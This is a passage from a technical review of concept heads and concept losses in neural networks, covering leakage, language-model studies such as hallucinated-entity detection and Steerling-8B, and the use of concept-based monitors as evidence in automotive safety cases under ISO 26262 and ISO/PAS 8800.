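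The score of Parisini and colleagues is becoming a standard, and *CBM-Bench* (2026) has adopted it for comparing bottleneck models. But a low score doesn't show that a network uses its concepts. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), an ordinary bottleneck model scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098, while ECBM scored only 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A concept head beside an ordinary decoder could also get a perfect score, because nothing pushes its predictions to contain extra information if the main output doesn't use them.

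### Whether leakage is always a fault

Parisini and colleagues consider leakage dangerous. They describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from concepts visible in a local biopsy, such as the tumour's grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may encode this information in its value for the grade. A doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for a reason unrelated to the grade.

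Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that real lists of concepts are almost never complete. A model that must recognize reptiles without a concept for scales will be inaccurate unless it gets that information another way. He argues that some leakage is harmless if the model still responds properly to corrections, and that training can ensure this by including the main loss computed with all concepts set to their true values. On this view, interventions are the practical test of whether a model uses its concepts, and the concepts need not be pure.

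Intervening on concepts is a weaker test if the model was trained with interventions. A concept embedding model has two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and an intervention selects the vector for the true value. Parisini and colleagues found that training with interventions can make this vector carry more information about the answer than the other one. Correcting a concept then improves the answer partly because it selects the vector with more information. They found this effect in two of five datasets, including the bird photographs. Laguna and colleagues' method is less prone to this effect because the encoder stays fixed while the decoder learns.

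Interventions with false values are also useful. If the decoder uses the concept, a false value should change the answer in the way the concept implies. We would have no reason to expect that change if the decoder were only using extra information attached to the true value. Laguna and colleagues edited the concepts in a network that had correctly recognized a grizzly bear, and changed its answer to "polar bear".

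## Concept losses in language models

Most experiments so far used networks that classify images. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its main task is usually to predict the next token. Each layer computes a separate activation vector for every token, so a concept head can make a prediction and send a gradient back to the encoder at every token, instead of once per image.

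Language models train on hundreds of billions of tokens, far more text than people can label with concepts, so other models have to supply the labels. Bottleneck models for text often get even their list of concepts from a language model, as *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) notes.

Three recent studies train the inner layers of language models with concept losses. *LLM Pretraining with Continuous Concepts* (Tack, Lanchantin et al., 2025) uses a concept loss to help models learn from less text. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi et al., 2025) uses one to detect invented names, dates and citations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail et al., 2026) introduces Steerling-8B, a model whose output is a sum of contributions from concepts.

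| Purpose | Concepts | Source of the labels | Unit with its own labels | Main output passes through the concepts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from less text | 32,768 | A smaller language model's activations | Token | Partly |
| Detecting invented details | 1 | A stronger language model with web search | Name, date or other detail | No |
| Steerling-8B | 33,732 | Language models and a trained annotator | Passage of about 150 to 256 tokens | Partly |

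### Concepts taken from a smaller model

Tack and colleagues took their concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. The hope is that each direction matches one recognizable idea. They used an existing autoencoder for GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Nobody chose or named the autoencoder's 32,768 directions beforehand, so they aren't quite concepts in the sense used so far. The researchers worked out afterwards what some of them represented, such as "website address".

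To label a token, they ran the text through GPT-2 and multiplied each direction's activation by the slope of GPT-2's loss on the next token. This estimates how much the direction influences that prediction. The four directions with the highest scores became the token's labels. The new model's loss at each token is

−ln P(next token) + 0.1 · L_concept

L_concept = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃ + ln p₄) / 4

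where p₁ to p₄ are the probabilities that a linear head assigns to the four labelled concepts. All 32,768 probabilities add up to 1, so the concepts compete with one another, whereas the earlier heads judged each concept separately. The lowest possible concept loss is ln 4, or 1.39, when each labelled concept gets a quarter of the probability. A head that treats all concepts as equally likely has a loss of 10.4. The gradient pushes the activations towards the average weight vector of the four labelled concepts, and away from the average over all concepts weighted by their predicted probabilities.

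The head takes its input from an early layer, the fourth or sixth depending on the model's size. The model then compresses the highest-scoring concepts into one vector and inserts it into the sequence after the token's activations. The later layers receive both, so the main output can depend on the predicted concepts but doesn't have to, as in the traffic sign classifiers that took attributes as an extra input.

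### How much text the concepts save

Tack and colleagues trained models with 69 million, 386 million and 1.38 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens each. The largest model needed about 43 billion fewer tokens, or 21.5%, to match the perplexity of a model trained only to predict the next token. (Perplexity is e raised to the average loss per token, so lower is better.)

The inserted vectors double the number of positions that the later layers process (about 18 of the 24 layers in the largest model). By a rough count, each token therefore takes about 1.7 times as much computation, and reaching the same perplexity takes around 30% more computation in total. The method is attractive mainly when text is scarcer than computing power.

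The next table compares models trained on 20 billion tokens. "Distillation" means training the new model to match GPT-2's next-token probabilities. Accuracy is the average over five tests of common sense and reasoning.

| Parameters | Perplexity: ordinary | Perplexity: distillation | Perplexity: concepts | Accuracy: ordinary | Accuracy: distillation | Accuracy: concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
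| 69 million | 25.3 | 25.2 | 24.7 | 42.7% | 42.8% | 42.9% |
| 386 million | 16.3 | 16.4 | 15.9 | 46.8% | 47.0% | 47.5% |
| 1.38 billion | 14.3 | 14.2 | 13.9 | 48.7% | 49.1% | 49.7% |

The gains are small but appear at every model size. Training on GPT-2's concepts helped a model eleven times its size, while training on GPT-2's predictions barely lowered perplexity. A larger model soon predicts text better than GPT-2, so copying GPT-2's predictions starts to hinder it.

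The ablations, run on the smallest model, tested the concept loss and the inserted vector separately and together. The concept loss alone, which is the variant closest to single concept enforcement, lowered perplexity modestly. Inserting the vector without a loss to tie it to concepts had little effect. Using both worked best, so most of the benefit seems to depend on feeding the predictions back into the network.

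Models with the same number of extra positions, filled with a learned vector that carried no concept, did worse, so extra computation doesn't explain the whole gain. Predicting GPT-2's raw activations instead of its concepts also gave worse results. Choosing labels by their influence on the next token improved token efficiency by 17.5% over choosing the most active concepts. None of the ablations used shuffled labels, though random labels had produced half of the gain in the tumour experiment.

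Tack and colleagues also edited the predicted concepts while the model was generating text. After the prompt "The best platform for buying tickets is the", raising the "website address" concept made the model generate web addresses. This suggests that the later layers use the inserted vector, but Tack and colleagues showed only a few examples and didn't measure how often such edits work.

### Training a model to reveal invented details

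Language models sometimes invent facts, and a reader can't easily tell which parts of a long answer are wrong. Obeso and colleagues trained a linear head to estimate, at each token, the probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. They compared training only the head, as a probe on the unchanged model, with also training low-rank adapters (LoRA) in all layers before the head. These adapters are small matrices added to the model's frozen weights.

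Claude Sonnet 4 labelled the long answers. It picked out names, dates, citations and similar details, searched the web for each one, and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as invented, so the concept is strictly "not confirmed by a web search". A human checker agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In passages with planted errors, the labelling system found 729 of 904 errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the correct details. The same system produced the test labels, so its errors limit how precisely anyone can measure the heads' accuracy.

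The labels cover whole details, but the error may be in only one token, such as the last two digits in "born in 2002". The loss therefore starts as an ordinary cross-entropy at every token, with ten times the weight on tokens inside a labelled detail, and gradually shifts during training to a cross-entropy on the highest token probability within each detail. One token with a high probability is then enough to flag a detail as invented, so a correct detail needs a low probability on every token.

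The table shows the area under the curve (AUC) for two sizes of the Llama language model.

| Test | 8 billion: unchanged | 8 billion: adapted | 70 billion: unchanged | 70 billion: adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| Long medical answers | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| Mathematics | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

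This is better evidence of enforcement than most of the image studies offer. Both heads are linear and read the same layer, so the improvement on new text can't come from a more flexible head. The adapters must have made the concept easier to read from the activations.

Training a network on a probe's output can also make the probe less reliable, but the gains held on medical answers and mathematics, which were not in the training data. One exception was on mathematics, where the larger model's head caught 69% of wrong solutions before adaptation and 65% after it, at a false alarm rate of 10%.

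### Keeping the model's text the same

Changing the encoder also changes what the model writes. To limit this, Obeso and colleagues minimize

(1 − λ) · L_head + λ · L_keep

One choice for L_keep is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the new and original models' probabilities for the next token:

Σ P_new(v) · ln(P_new(v) / P_original(v))

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only if the two models make identical predictions. If the original model gives two tokens a 50% chance each, a divergence of 0.005 means a shift to 55% and 45%, and a divergence of 0.10 means a shift to 72% and 28%. The other choice is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, which keeps the model fluent but doesn't tie it to its original predictions.

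The next table shows how much each choice reduced the smaller model's performance. The win rate is how often another language model rated the new model's answers above the original's, so 50% means no change. General knowledge is accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test.

| Training | KL divergence | Win rate | General knowledge | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model unchanged | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
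| Adapted, no L_keep | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Next-token loss, λ = 0.01 | 0.050 | 34.4% | 67.4% | 0.894 |
| Next-token loss, λ = 0.5 | 0.061 | 47.2% | 72.1% | 0.888 |
| KL divergence, λ = 0.01 | 0.051 | 32.5% | 67.6% | 0.894 |
| KL divergence, λ = 0.5 | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

The main results, which had the best detection scores, used the next-token loss with λ = 0.01, but that version of the smaller model lost about two thirds of its comparisons with the original. Training with the KL divergence and λ = 0.5 did no measurable harm to the model, and the head kept about 90% of the improvement in AUC. Obeso and colleagues recommend the KL term for this reason.

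The KL term also discourages the decoder from making new use of the strengthened concept, because it penalizes any change in the text. As a result, invented details become easier to detect, but the model is no less likely to invent them. Obeso and colleagues noticed that some models adapted with little regularization admitted uncertainty more often, which hints that the decoder had begun to use the concept, but they didn't test this systematically.

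Instead, a rule outside the model can use the head's output, like the check that rejected traffic sign predictions. Obeso and colleagues stopped the larger model's answer whenever the head's probability passed 0.5 at any token, and replaced it with a statement that the model didn't know. Without the rule, the model answered 761 of 1,000 short factual questions, about 212 correctly and 549 incorrectly. With the rule, it answered 191, about 96 correctly and 95 incorrectly. The rule removed most of the wrong answers, but also more than half of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider the method not yet reliable enough for practical use.

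### Labelling a trillion tokens

The company Guide Labs trained Steerling-8B, a diffusion language model with eight billion parameters, on 1.35 trillion tokens, using concept labels from the start. Diffusion language models learn by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one.

Madsen and colleagues first had to create the list of concepts. A language model tagged 44 million passages in free-form text, producing 14 million different tags, which a clustering algorithm sorted into 80,000 groups. The researchers discarded incoherent groups, had the language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. Including a few fixed labels for attributes such as tone, the final list had 33,732 concepts. They then trained a smaller network to assign the concepts and ran it on 11 billion passages.

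People read words typical of a concept and rated how well different names fitted them, from 1 to 5. The machine's names averaged 3.98, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. This test covered only 34 concepts and did not check how well the concepts were assigned to passages. A language model rated the relevance of the assigned concepts at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means barely present, so many labels mark something that a passage only touches on. The annotator also limits the number of concepts per passage, and the loss treats any concept it leaves out as absent.

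### A loss for whole passages

The labels show that a concept appears somewhere in a passage, but not where. The head estimates a probability p at each hidden token, and Madsen and colleagues combine these into a probability for the passage:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

This would be the probability that at least one token expresses the concept if the tokens were independent. The concept loss is the usual cross-entropy between P and the passage's label. For a head with one neuron per concept, the gradient at token t in a passage with the concept works out as

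−λ · ((1 − P) / P) · pₜ · w

The push along w is therefore strongest at the tokens where the head is already most confident. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1, P is 0.55, and the first token gets five times the push of the second. This lets training find the relevant tokens without labels for their positions. But the head doesn't have to assign a high probability to any one token. In a passage of 100 hidden tokens, a probability of 0.05 at each gives P = 0.994, so the loss is nearly zero.

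The reported concept loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the head detects concepts. The annotator assigned about 8 of the 33,732 concepts to each passage in its test set. A head that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, about 8 in 33,732, would have a loss of about 0.0023. With so many rare concepts, a measure that counts only the concepts present, such as the share of them that the head finds, would be more informative.

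### Whether Steerling's output depends on its concepts

Because lists of concepts are rarely complete, some language models add an unlabelled channel beside the labelled concepts, as the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) describes. Steerling has two such channels. It splits the activations h just before the output into

h = (labelled concepts) + (unlabelled concepts) + (residual)

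Each concept contributes its predicted probability times a learned vector. The model learns about 101,000 unlabelled concepts by itself. Guide Labs reports in *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) that these include British spelling and broken Unicode characters. The residual is the rest of h.

The final step is linear, so one can calculate exactly how much each concept adds to the score of each possible token. But the concept contributions and the residual's contribution sum to the full score for any set of concepts, good or bad, because the residual is defined as whatever the concepts leave out. If someone sets a concept's probability to zero and keeps the residual fixed, the scores change by exactly that concept's contribution. If the model recalculates the residual, the new residual replaces the missing contribution and the scores don't change.

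To make the concept terms matter, Madsen and colleagues randomly dropped parts of the residual during training, and they often replaced the predicted concepts with the labelled ones, which also discourages leakage. They tried removing the residual entirely, but performance suffered enough that they kept it.

The result is measured by "concept contribution", the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, which reached 0.876 before instruction training. This figure combines labelled and unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much the output depends on concepts with known names. The calculation also adds up absolute values. If the labelled concepts add 5 to a score, the unlabelled ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the concept contribution is 10/11, or 91%, although the concepts cancel out and the net score comes entirely from the residual.

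The labelled and unlabelled parts may also overlap. Madsen and colleagues penalize correlation between them, but their measure of overlap rose from 1.55 to 2.86 during instruction training, which taught the model to follow requests.

### What the concepts cost

On seven benchmarks, Steerling-8B averaged 51.6%, compared with 48.2% to 67.3% for six open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computation. After instruction training, it averaged 33.6% on a different set of six benchmarks, compared with 27.9% to 55.4% for five such models. These comparisons don't isolate how much the concepts lower the scores, because the models also differ in their data and training. Comparing Steerling-8B with an eight-billion-parameter copy trained the same way without concepts would measure this effect, but Madsen and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

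They did train smaller models with and without concepts, over a thousandfold range of computation. The loss fell slightly faster with computation in the models with concepts. They don't count this as an advantage, because the concept parts make up about 89% of a model with ten million parameters but only 4% of Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage and makes the later improvement look steeper. Still, the result suggests that the penalty for using a fixed list of concepts doesn't grow as models get larger.

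### Steering needed its own training

Madsen and colleagues steer the model towards each of 72 randomly chosen concepts by adding the concept's vector to the activations in several layers while the model writes. A language model then scores the text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and for quality.

| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, no steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
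| After pretraining, concept named in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| After pretraining, steering | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| After further training, steering | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

In a model trained with a concept loss on more than a trillion tokens, steering produced the concept more strongly than prompting for it did, but the text was much worse. About a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength, and Madsen and colleagues link this problem to rarer concepts. They attribute both failures to training the model without added concept vectors.

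The further training therefore included short phases with labels for individual tokens. These phases added a concept's vector at the tokens that express it and trained the model both to detect the concept there and to favour words typical of it. Laguna and colleagues had similarly trained an image network's decoder to respond to edited concepts.

In a comparison of two shorter runs, the steering phases mainly improved the quality of the text, which scored 1.14 with them and 0.99 with further training alone. The concept score was 1.24 with them and 1.21 without them, and general performance hardly changed.

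In its announcement of the model, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs claims that steering can replace thousands of safety training examples. The tests with random concepts don't establish this, because they show only that adding a concept's vector can change the text. That effect is partly built in, since the final step turns any such vector directly into higher scores for some words.

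## Concept heads as evidence in a car safety case

Concept enforcement came out of an attempt to get neural networks through a car safety assessment. Engineers verify car software against precisely stated requirements, but they can't state a requirement about a person's head if nothing in the network represents one. In *Concept Enforcement and Modularization for the ISO 26262 Safety Case*, Schwalbe and Schmid (2019) proposed a doctoral project in which concept outputs would represent the concepts needed to state such requirements and divide the network into smaller parts. Schwalbe and Schels developed this into a safety argument the following year.

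### Safety cases and goal structuring notation

ISO 26262 is the main functional safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) summarizes it as covering random hardware faults and systematic faults. A memory chip wearing out is a random fault. A systematic fault comes from the design, so it recurs whenever the same conditions do, as when a pedestrian detector misses everyone in a wheelchair.

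The standard defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A manufacturer uses a safety case to argue that a system meets this definition. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) describes a safety case as written evidence that soundly and persuasively supports the claim that a system is safe enough for its particular use and surroundings.

Goal structuring notation draws such an argument as a tree. The top box holds the main claim, called a goal. Below it, strategy boxes explain how the claim breaks down into smaller ones, and the lowest boxes name the evidence, called solutions. An assessor can then check whether the boxes below each box support it.

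### The branch that rests on concepts

Schwalbe and Schels drew a tree for systems that contain a neural network. One line through it leads to concept heads:

1. The system is acceptably safe to operate.
2. Systematic faults in the network are unlikely.
3. The network uses correct concepts and relations.
4. The network uses the essential concepts.
5. Evidence: concept analysis and enforcement.

Good performance on representative tests and robustness to small changes in the input also support the claim that systematic faults are unlikely. Schwalbe and Schels thought these were not enough for camera images, because the range of possible inputs is too complex. They therefore also asked for evidence that experts judge the network's internal workings to be sensible. A network that reads speed limits, for example, should be able to detect and distinguish digits.

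Schwalbe and Schels's tree divides "correct concepts and relations" into what the network represents and how it reasons with it. Engineers can get evidence about reasoning by extracting rules from the network or checking it against given rules. For representation, they could already visualize features or see which parts of an image mattered, but these methods are qualitative. Schwalbe and Schels proposed concept heads because their accuracy gives a quantitative measure, and because a concept loss might improve that accuracy.

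Concept heads are also useful in a separate branch of the tree, for the claim that the system prevents, detects or mitigates any remaining faults.

### From concepts to enforced rules

The proposed workflow has five steps.

1. **Choose the concepts.** Schwalbe and Schels suggest two sources: the concepts that a program needs to generate artificial scenes for the task, and those that networks for similar tasks already represent.
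2. **Build a formal vocabulary.** Each concept becomes a term, such as Head(p) for "there is a head at position p". Relations such as "belongs to" or "is above" connect the terms.
3. **Write rules.** Some come from physics ("pedestrians usually don't fly") and some from how things are composed ("a head usually belongs to a pedestrian"). Others state safety limits, for instance that detection shouldn't depend on the colour of a pedestrian's clothes.
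4. **Verify the rules.** Solvers can prove some properties of a network for every input in a specified range. Some solvers calculate upper and lower bounds on the outputs, while others handle general linear constraints.
5. **Enforce the rules where necessary.** Schwalbe and Schels considered two methods most promising: retraining on counterexamples and adding a term to the loss.

A proof in the fourth step would be about the network's outputs. It could show that the pedestrian output is high whenever the "head" output is high, but not that the "head" output is high when the camera sees a head. Evidence for that still has to come from tests on labelled images.

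Schwalbe and Schels expected that engineers could fine-tune a trained network to add concept outputs without harming its performance. Their experiment fitted digit heads to an unchanged sign classifier and did not test this expectation or any of the rules.

### One rule, worked through

Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks Using Fuzzy Logic*, later carried out such a check on pedestrian detectors. Their rule was that heads and limbs belong to a person:

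BodyPart(p) → Person(p)

Here p is a pixel. A concept head gives the probability a that the pixel shows a body part. The detector gives b, the score of the box it has drawn around a person there, or zero if there is no box. Ordinary logic would first turn both numbers into yes or no. Fuzzy logic allows degrees of truth, and one version of it gives the rule the truth value

F = 1 − a + ab

The alarm strength is 1 − F, which simplifies to a(1 − b). It is high only when the concept head finds a body part and the detector finds no person.

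| Body part (a) | Person (b) | Alarm | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.045 | Both outputs found the person |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.81 | The detector missed a person, the concept head was wrong, or the rule has an exception, such as a puppet |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.09 | Nobody is there, or both outputs missed the person |
| 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.005 | The rule demands nothing without a body part |

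A violation therefore shows that two outputs disagree, but not which one is wrong. Fuzzy logic also makes borderline disagreements count for less. If a is 0.55 and b is 0.45, the alarm is only 0.30, whereas ordinary logic with a threshold of 0.5 would raise a full alarm.

Enforcing the rule by adding the same formula, a(1 − b), to the training loss could make the network worse at finding heads. The slope of this term is −a in b and 1 − b in a. In the second row of the table these are −0.9 and 0.9, so lowering the network's confidence in the body part reduces the term just as fast as raising its confidence in the person. Keeping the concept loss in the total would counteract this, because it penalizes the network for missing a labelled head. Schwalbe and colleagues left fine-tuning on the rule to future work.

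### The check on two pedestrian detectors

Schwalbe and colleagues tested the rule on two detectors, Mask R-CNN and the smaller EfficientDet D1. They did not change either detector, so their concept heads were probes. Each head was a 1×1 convolution on one layer, trained to mark eyes, arms, wrists, legs or ankles.

The heads were far from perfect. The table gives their overlap with the true regions, measured by the set intersection over union introduced for traffic signs, at the best threshold for each head.

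| Concept | Mask R-CNN | EfficientDet D1 |
|---|---|---|
| Eye | 0.436 | 0.340 |
| Arm | 0.330 | 0.305 |
| Leg | 0.326 | 0.310 |
| Ankle | 0.210 | 0.142 |
| Wrist | 0.184 | 0.150 |

Even so, the alarm helped identify individual pixels where the detector had missed a person, with an area under the curve (AUC) of about 0.83 for Mask R-CNN and up to 0.85 for EfficientDet.

It was much less informative about whole images. Schwalbe and colleagues counted an image as faulty if the detector had missed a person across at least half of some 33-by-33-pixel window. The AUC for finding faulty images was at most 0.632 for Mask R-CNN and 0.696 for EfficientDet. Fuzzy logic improved on ordinary logic by only 0.01 to 0.02. Fuzzy logic helped more when the alarm threshold was left at its default of 0.5, where the F1 score for EfficientDet was between 0.50 and 0.59 with fuzzy logic and about 0.42 without it.

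For EfficientDet, the paper reports that the monitor can find at least 98% of faulty images while at least 60% of its alarms are correct. Schwalbe and colleagues also report an F10 score, which combines the two percentages but gives far more weight to finding faulty images. All six versions of the monitor scored 0.993 on EfficientDet and 0.975 on Mask R-CNN. A monitor that flagged every image would get the same scores if about 59% and 28% of the images were faulty. The paper reports that 27.7% of images were faulty, which matches Mask R-CNN, so the share for EfficientDet is probably near 59%. If so, the setting that finds 98% of faulty images is hardly better than flagging every image, which would find all of them with about 59% of alarms correct.

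The opposite setting is more useful. At least 95% of the monitor's alarms were correct, though it was guaranteed to find only 10% of the faulty images. A monitor like this can't show that a detector is working, but its alarms deserve attention.

A second rule, that a person should have a body part, flags false detections of people. Its AUC was between 0.889 and 0.986, depending on the detector and the logic. But false boxes were rare, at 1.60% of Mask R-CNN's predicted boxes and 0.03% of EfficientDet's, so even a good ranking produces mostly false alarms. The best F1 score for any version was 0.251.

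Averaging the truth value over all pixels gives a consistency score for each detector. With the version of fuzzy logic above and calibrated concept heads, the score was 0.991 for Mask R-CNN and 0.977 for EfficientDet. Both are close to 1 partly because the rule holds automatically wherever there is no body part. EfficientDet's larger shortfall from 1 (0.023, compared with 0.009) suggests that it, the smaller detector, broke the rule more often, but its concept heads were also worse, which may explain part of the difference.

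Schwalbe and colleagues also used the violations to find specific weaknesses. In the lowest-scoring images, Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small around people whose bodies were visually split by an object, and it confused human features with those of animals and puppets. EfficientDet missed people whose faces were only slightly hidden. An engineer can respond to these findings by adding suitable training images.

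### Splitting a network at its concepts

Schwalbe and Schels also wanted to use concepts to make the safety argument smaller. They cite earlier work for the claim that the effort of arguing for a network's safety grows exponentially with its size. Two small networks would then be much easier to assess than one large one, provided each has a clear job and people understand what passes between them.

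Their procedure starts by finding the concepts a trained network has learned. The engineer then prunes the network heavily, deleting connections with small weights, and looks for a place to divide it into one part that computes the concepts and another that interprets them. After cutting the network there, the engineer tests both parts, retrains them if necessary, and assesses each separately. In a car, the first part might describe the road scene and the second might plan a path through it.

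Concept heads alone don't create such a cut. If a layer has 100,352 activations, as in the GoogLeNet example, and ten concept heads, the decoder still receives all the activations. An assessor who understands the ten concepts therefore understands only a small part of the decoder's input. To make the concepts the interface, the engineer has to pass only their predicted values to the decoder. This produces a concept bottleneck model, which may be less accurate.

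Leakage also makes it harder to assess the parts separately. If the second part has learned to use extra information in the predicted concepts, as in Parisini and colleagues' experiments, its results on true concept values don't show how it will behave in the whole network. Anyone who splits a network therefore has to train or test the second part on both true and predicted values, and then test the whole system again.

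Schwalbe and Schels didn't try the procedure. Pruning makes it harder to predict how well the procedure would work, because removing connections can change both the main output and the concepts.

### Is the concept represented?

The evidence for the bottom claim in the tree is an accurate concept head, but this supports the narrower claim that the layer represents the concept on data like the test data.

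Animals in photographs usually stand in front of vegetation and seldom on a road, so a head trained on such photographs to detect "animal" can partly learn to detect vegetation. It would then do well on ordinary test images but badly on an animal crossing the road, which is the case that matters for a car. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* tested for this problem by cutting objects out of their images and pasting them onto other backgrounds, using more than 50 concepts and seven networks. Concept heads frequently depended on the background, and some did worse on road scenes.

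The same method helps locate the fault. If a head improves after training on random backgrounds, the fault lay at least partly in its original training images. If it still does badly on some backgrounds, the network's own representation may be biased, which would be more serious for a safety case. The head's accuracy on ordinary images would not have revealed either problem.

### Does the network use it?

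The claim in the tree is that the network uses the essential concepts. In her 2023 overview, Schwalbe requires a method of gathering evidence to be appropriate, meaning that in theory it measures what is needed. By this standard, a head's accuracy isn't appropriate evidence of use, because a head can predict a concept almost perfectly even when the decoder doesn't use it.

Schwalbe and Schels list a suitable measurement, the derivative of the main output along the concept embedding. They didn't report it for their sign classifier, and the derivative can mislead when the embedding is slightly wrong. A stronger safety case would include interventions, such as changing the represented digit from 3 to 8 while leaving everything else as it is, and checking whether "speed limit 30" becomes "speed limit 80".

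A concept head's accuracy is weaker evidence that a network uses the concept if the network was trained with a concept loss, even though the concept may be easier to read. When a head succeeds on an ordinary network, the network may have learned the concept because the main task required it. When the network was trained with a concept loss, it may also have learned the concept because of that loss.

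### Does use make faults unlikely?

Even if interventions show that a detector uses "head" and "leg", it may combine them badly. For example, it may require both and so miss anyone whose legs are hidden behind a parked car. In the tree, this problem falls under the claim about sensible reasoning, so neither claim is sufficient alone.

There is also no agreed way to turn such evidence into a probability. The tree includes the claim that systematic faults are unlikely, but a head's accuracy, a derivative and a list of satisfied rules don't give a rate of missed pedestrians per thousand kilometres. Choosing which concepts are "essential" is also a judgement, since a network might recognize people reliably from their movement or outline without representing ankles.

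### A run-time check needs a weaker claim

The consistency monitor avoids most of these questions. It can work whether or not the detector uses "arm", as long as a visible arm without a detected person is often a sign of a missed person. An engineer can measure how often this happens, as Schwalbe and colleagues did. In the safety tree, this result and the check of traffic signs against their attributes both belong under the claim that the system detects remaining faults, not under the claim about correct concepts.

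The two uses of a concept head may conflict. If the detector relied entirely on body parts to find people, the concept heads and the detector would fail together whenever the encoder failed to represent those parts, and the monitor would give no warning. A monitor is most useful when its errors differ from those of the output it checks, but concept heads that share an encoder with the detector can't be fully independent of it.

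Thomas and Conrad (2025) reach a related conclusion about driverless trains in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*. They start from the problem that nobody can trace a network's parameters back to individual requirements. They suggest dividing the operating conditions into many small, precisely described situations and using explanation methods to find the parts of the network that help meet the requirement for each one. Concept heads could contribute to this, although the paper doesn't discuss them.

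But Thomas and Conrad estimate that all the evidence about a single learned component would support only a low level of safety integrity, which isn't enough for most safety-critical uses. The rest of the safety integrity has to come from the surrounding system. They list conventional components that check learned ones, monitors for unfamiliar inputs, and comparisons with other kinds of information, such as maps, satellite positioning and wheel measurements. A map doesn't share an encoder with the camera network, so it can reveal errors that a concept head would miss.

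### What the standards ask for now

When Schwalbe and Schels wrote their paper, ISO 26262 had no provisions for faults specific to neural networks. The current document on these faults is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. It adapts ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but whose design is inadequate for the situation.

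ISO/PAS 8800 requires each project to make its own assurance argument and doesn't prescribe a set of tests. ISO explains that applications vary too much, and the technology changes too quickly, for detailed requirements on how to reach an acceptable level of risk. A manufacturer can use the kind of tree that Schwalbe and Schels drew, but has to justify every step.

The August 2024 ISO draft addresses interpretability in three informative annexes, which give guidance without imposing requirements. One lists "interpretable latent features" among the safety measures for training, next to attention and saliency maps. Another covers identifying software units within neural networks, which is close to the idea of splitting a network at its concepts. The third treats explainability as a safety-related property.

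*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), a worked example for the British standards body BSI, derives three safety requirements for a traffic sign detector's handling of stop signs. The detector has to find a sign within 80 metres in 95% of frames, report no sign that isn't there in more than 99% of frames, and place each sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. All three concern the output, so a network could meet them without representing any particular concept. Adding a concept head with its own loss could still serve as a development measure. ISO/PAS 8800 would then require an argument that the chosen measures are effective, and the natural evidence would be a comparison with a network trained without the concept loss.

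Priyadershi, Pitale and colleagues (2026), in *Output Type Before Quality*, asked more directly what kind of explanation the standards call for. They derived 19 criteria from ISO/PAS 8800, ISO 26262, ISO 21448 and a University of York guideline, and scored six types of explanation method against them. They concluded that the stages of identifying hazards, managing data and investigating incidents need causal evidence. Even an accurate ranking of important features, for instance, can't show a chain of causes from darkness to a dangerous manoeuvre.

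Priyadershi and colleagues did not include concept heads among the six methods they scored. By the same reasoning, though, a head's accuracy shows only an association between activations and labels, while intervening on the concept measures an effect on the output. This matches the distinction between representing a concept and using it. The conclusion depends on how one reads the standards, since Priyadershi and colleagues chose to interpret "causal" strictly, as what happens under an intervention. They also did the scoring themselves.

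In their experiment with a driving network, the causal model they fitted linked only three of seven kinds of image disturbance to changes in the planned path, while a simple comparison of clean and disturbed images found effects for all seven. Evidence of the right type can still be wrong or incomplete. Priyadershi and colleagues therefore accept using correlational methods to screen for problems, as long as nobody presents them as the main causal evidence.

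The rules are likely to change. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026, and in October it registered two parts of a planned series of full standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 will define the terms, and Part 2 will set general requirements for any AI method. Later parts are to add detail for specific methods such as machine learning, so any firm requirement about what a network represents would more likely appear in those parts.
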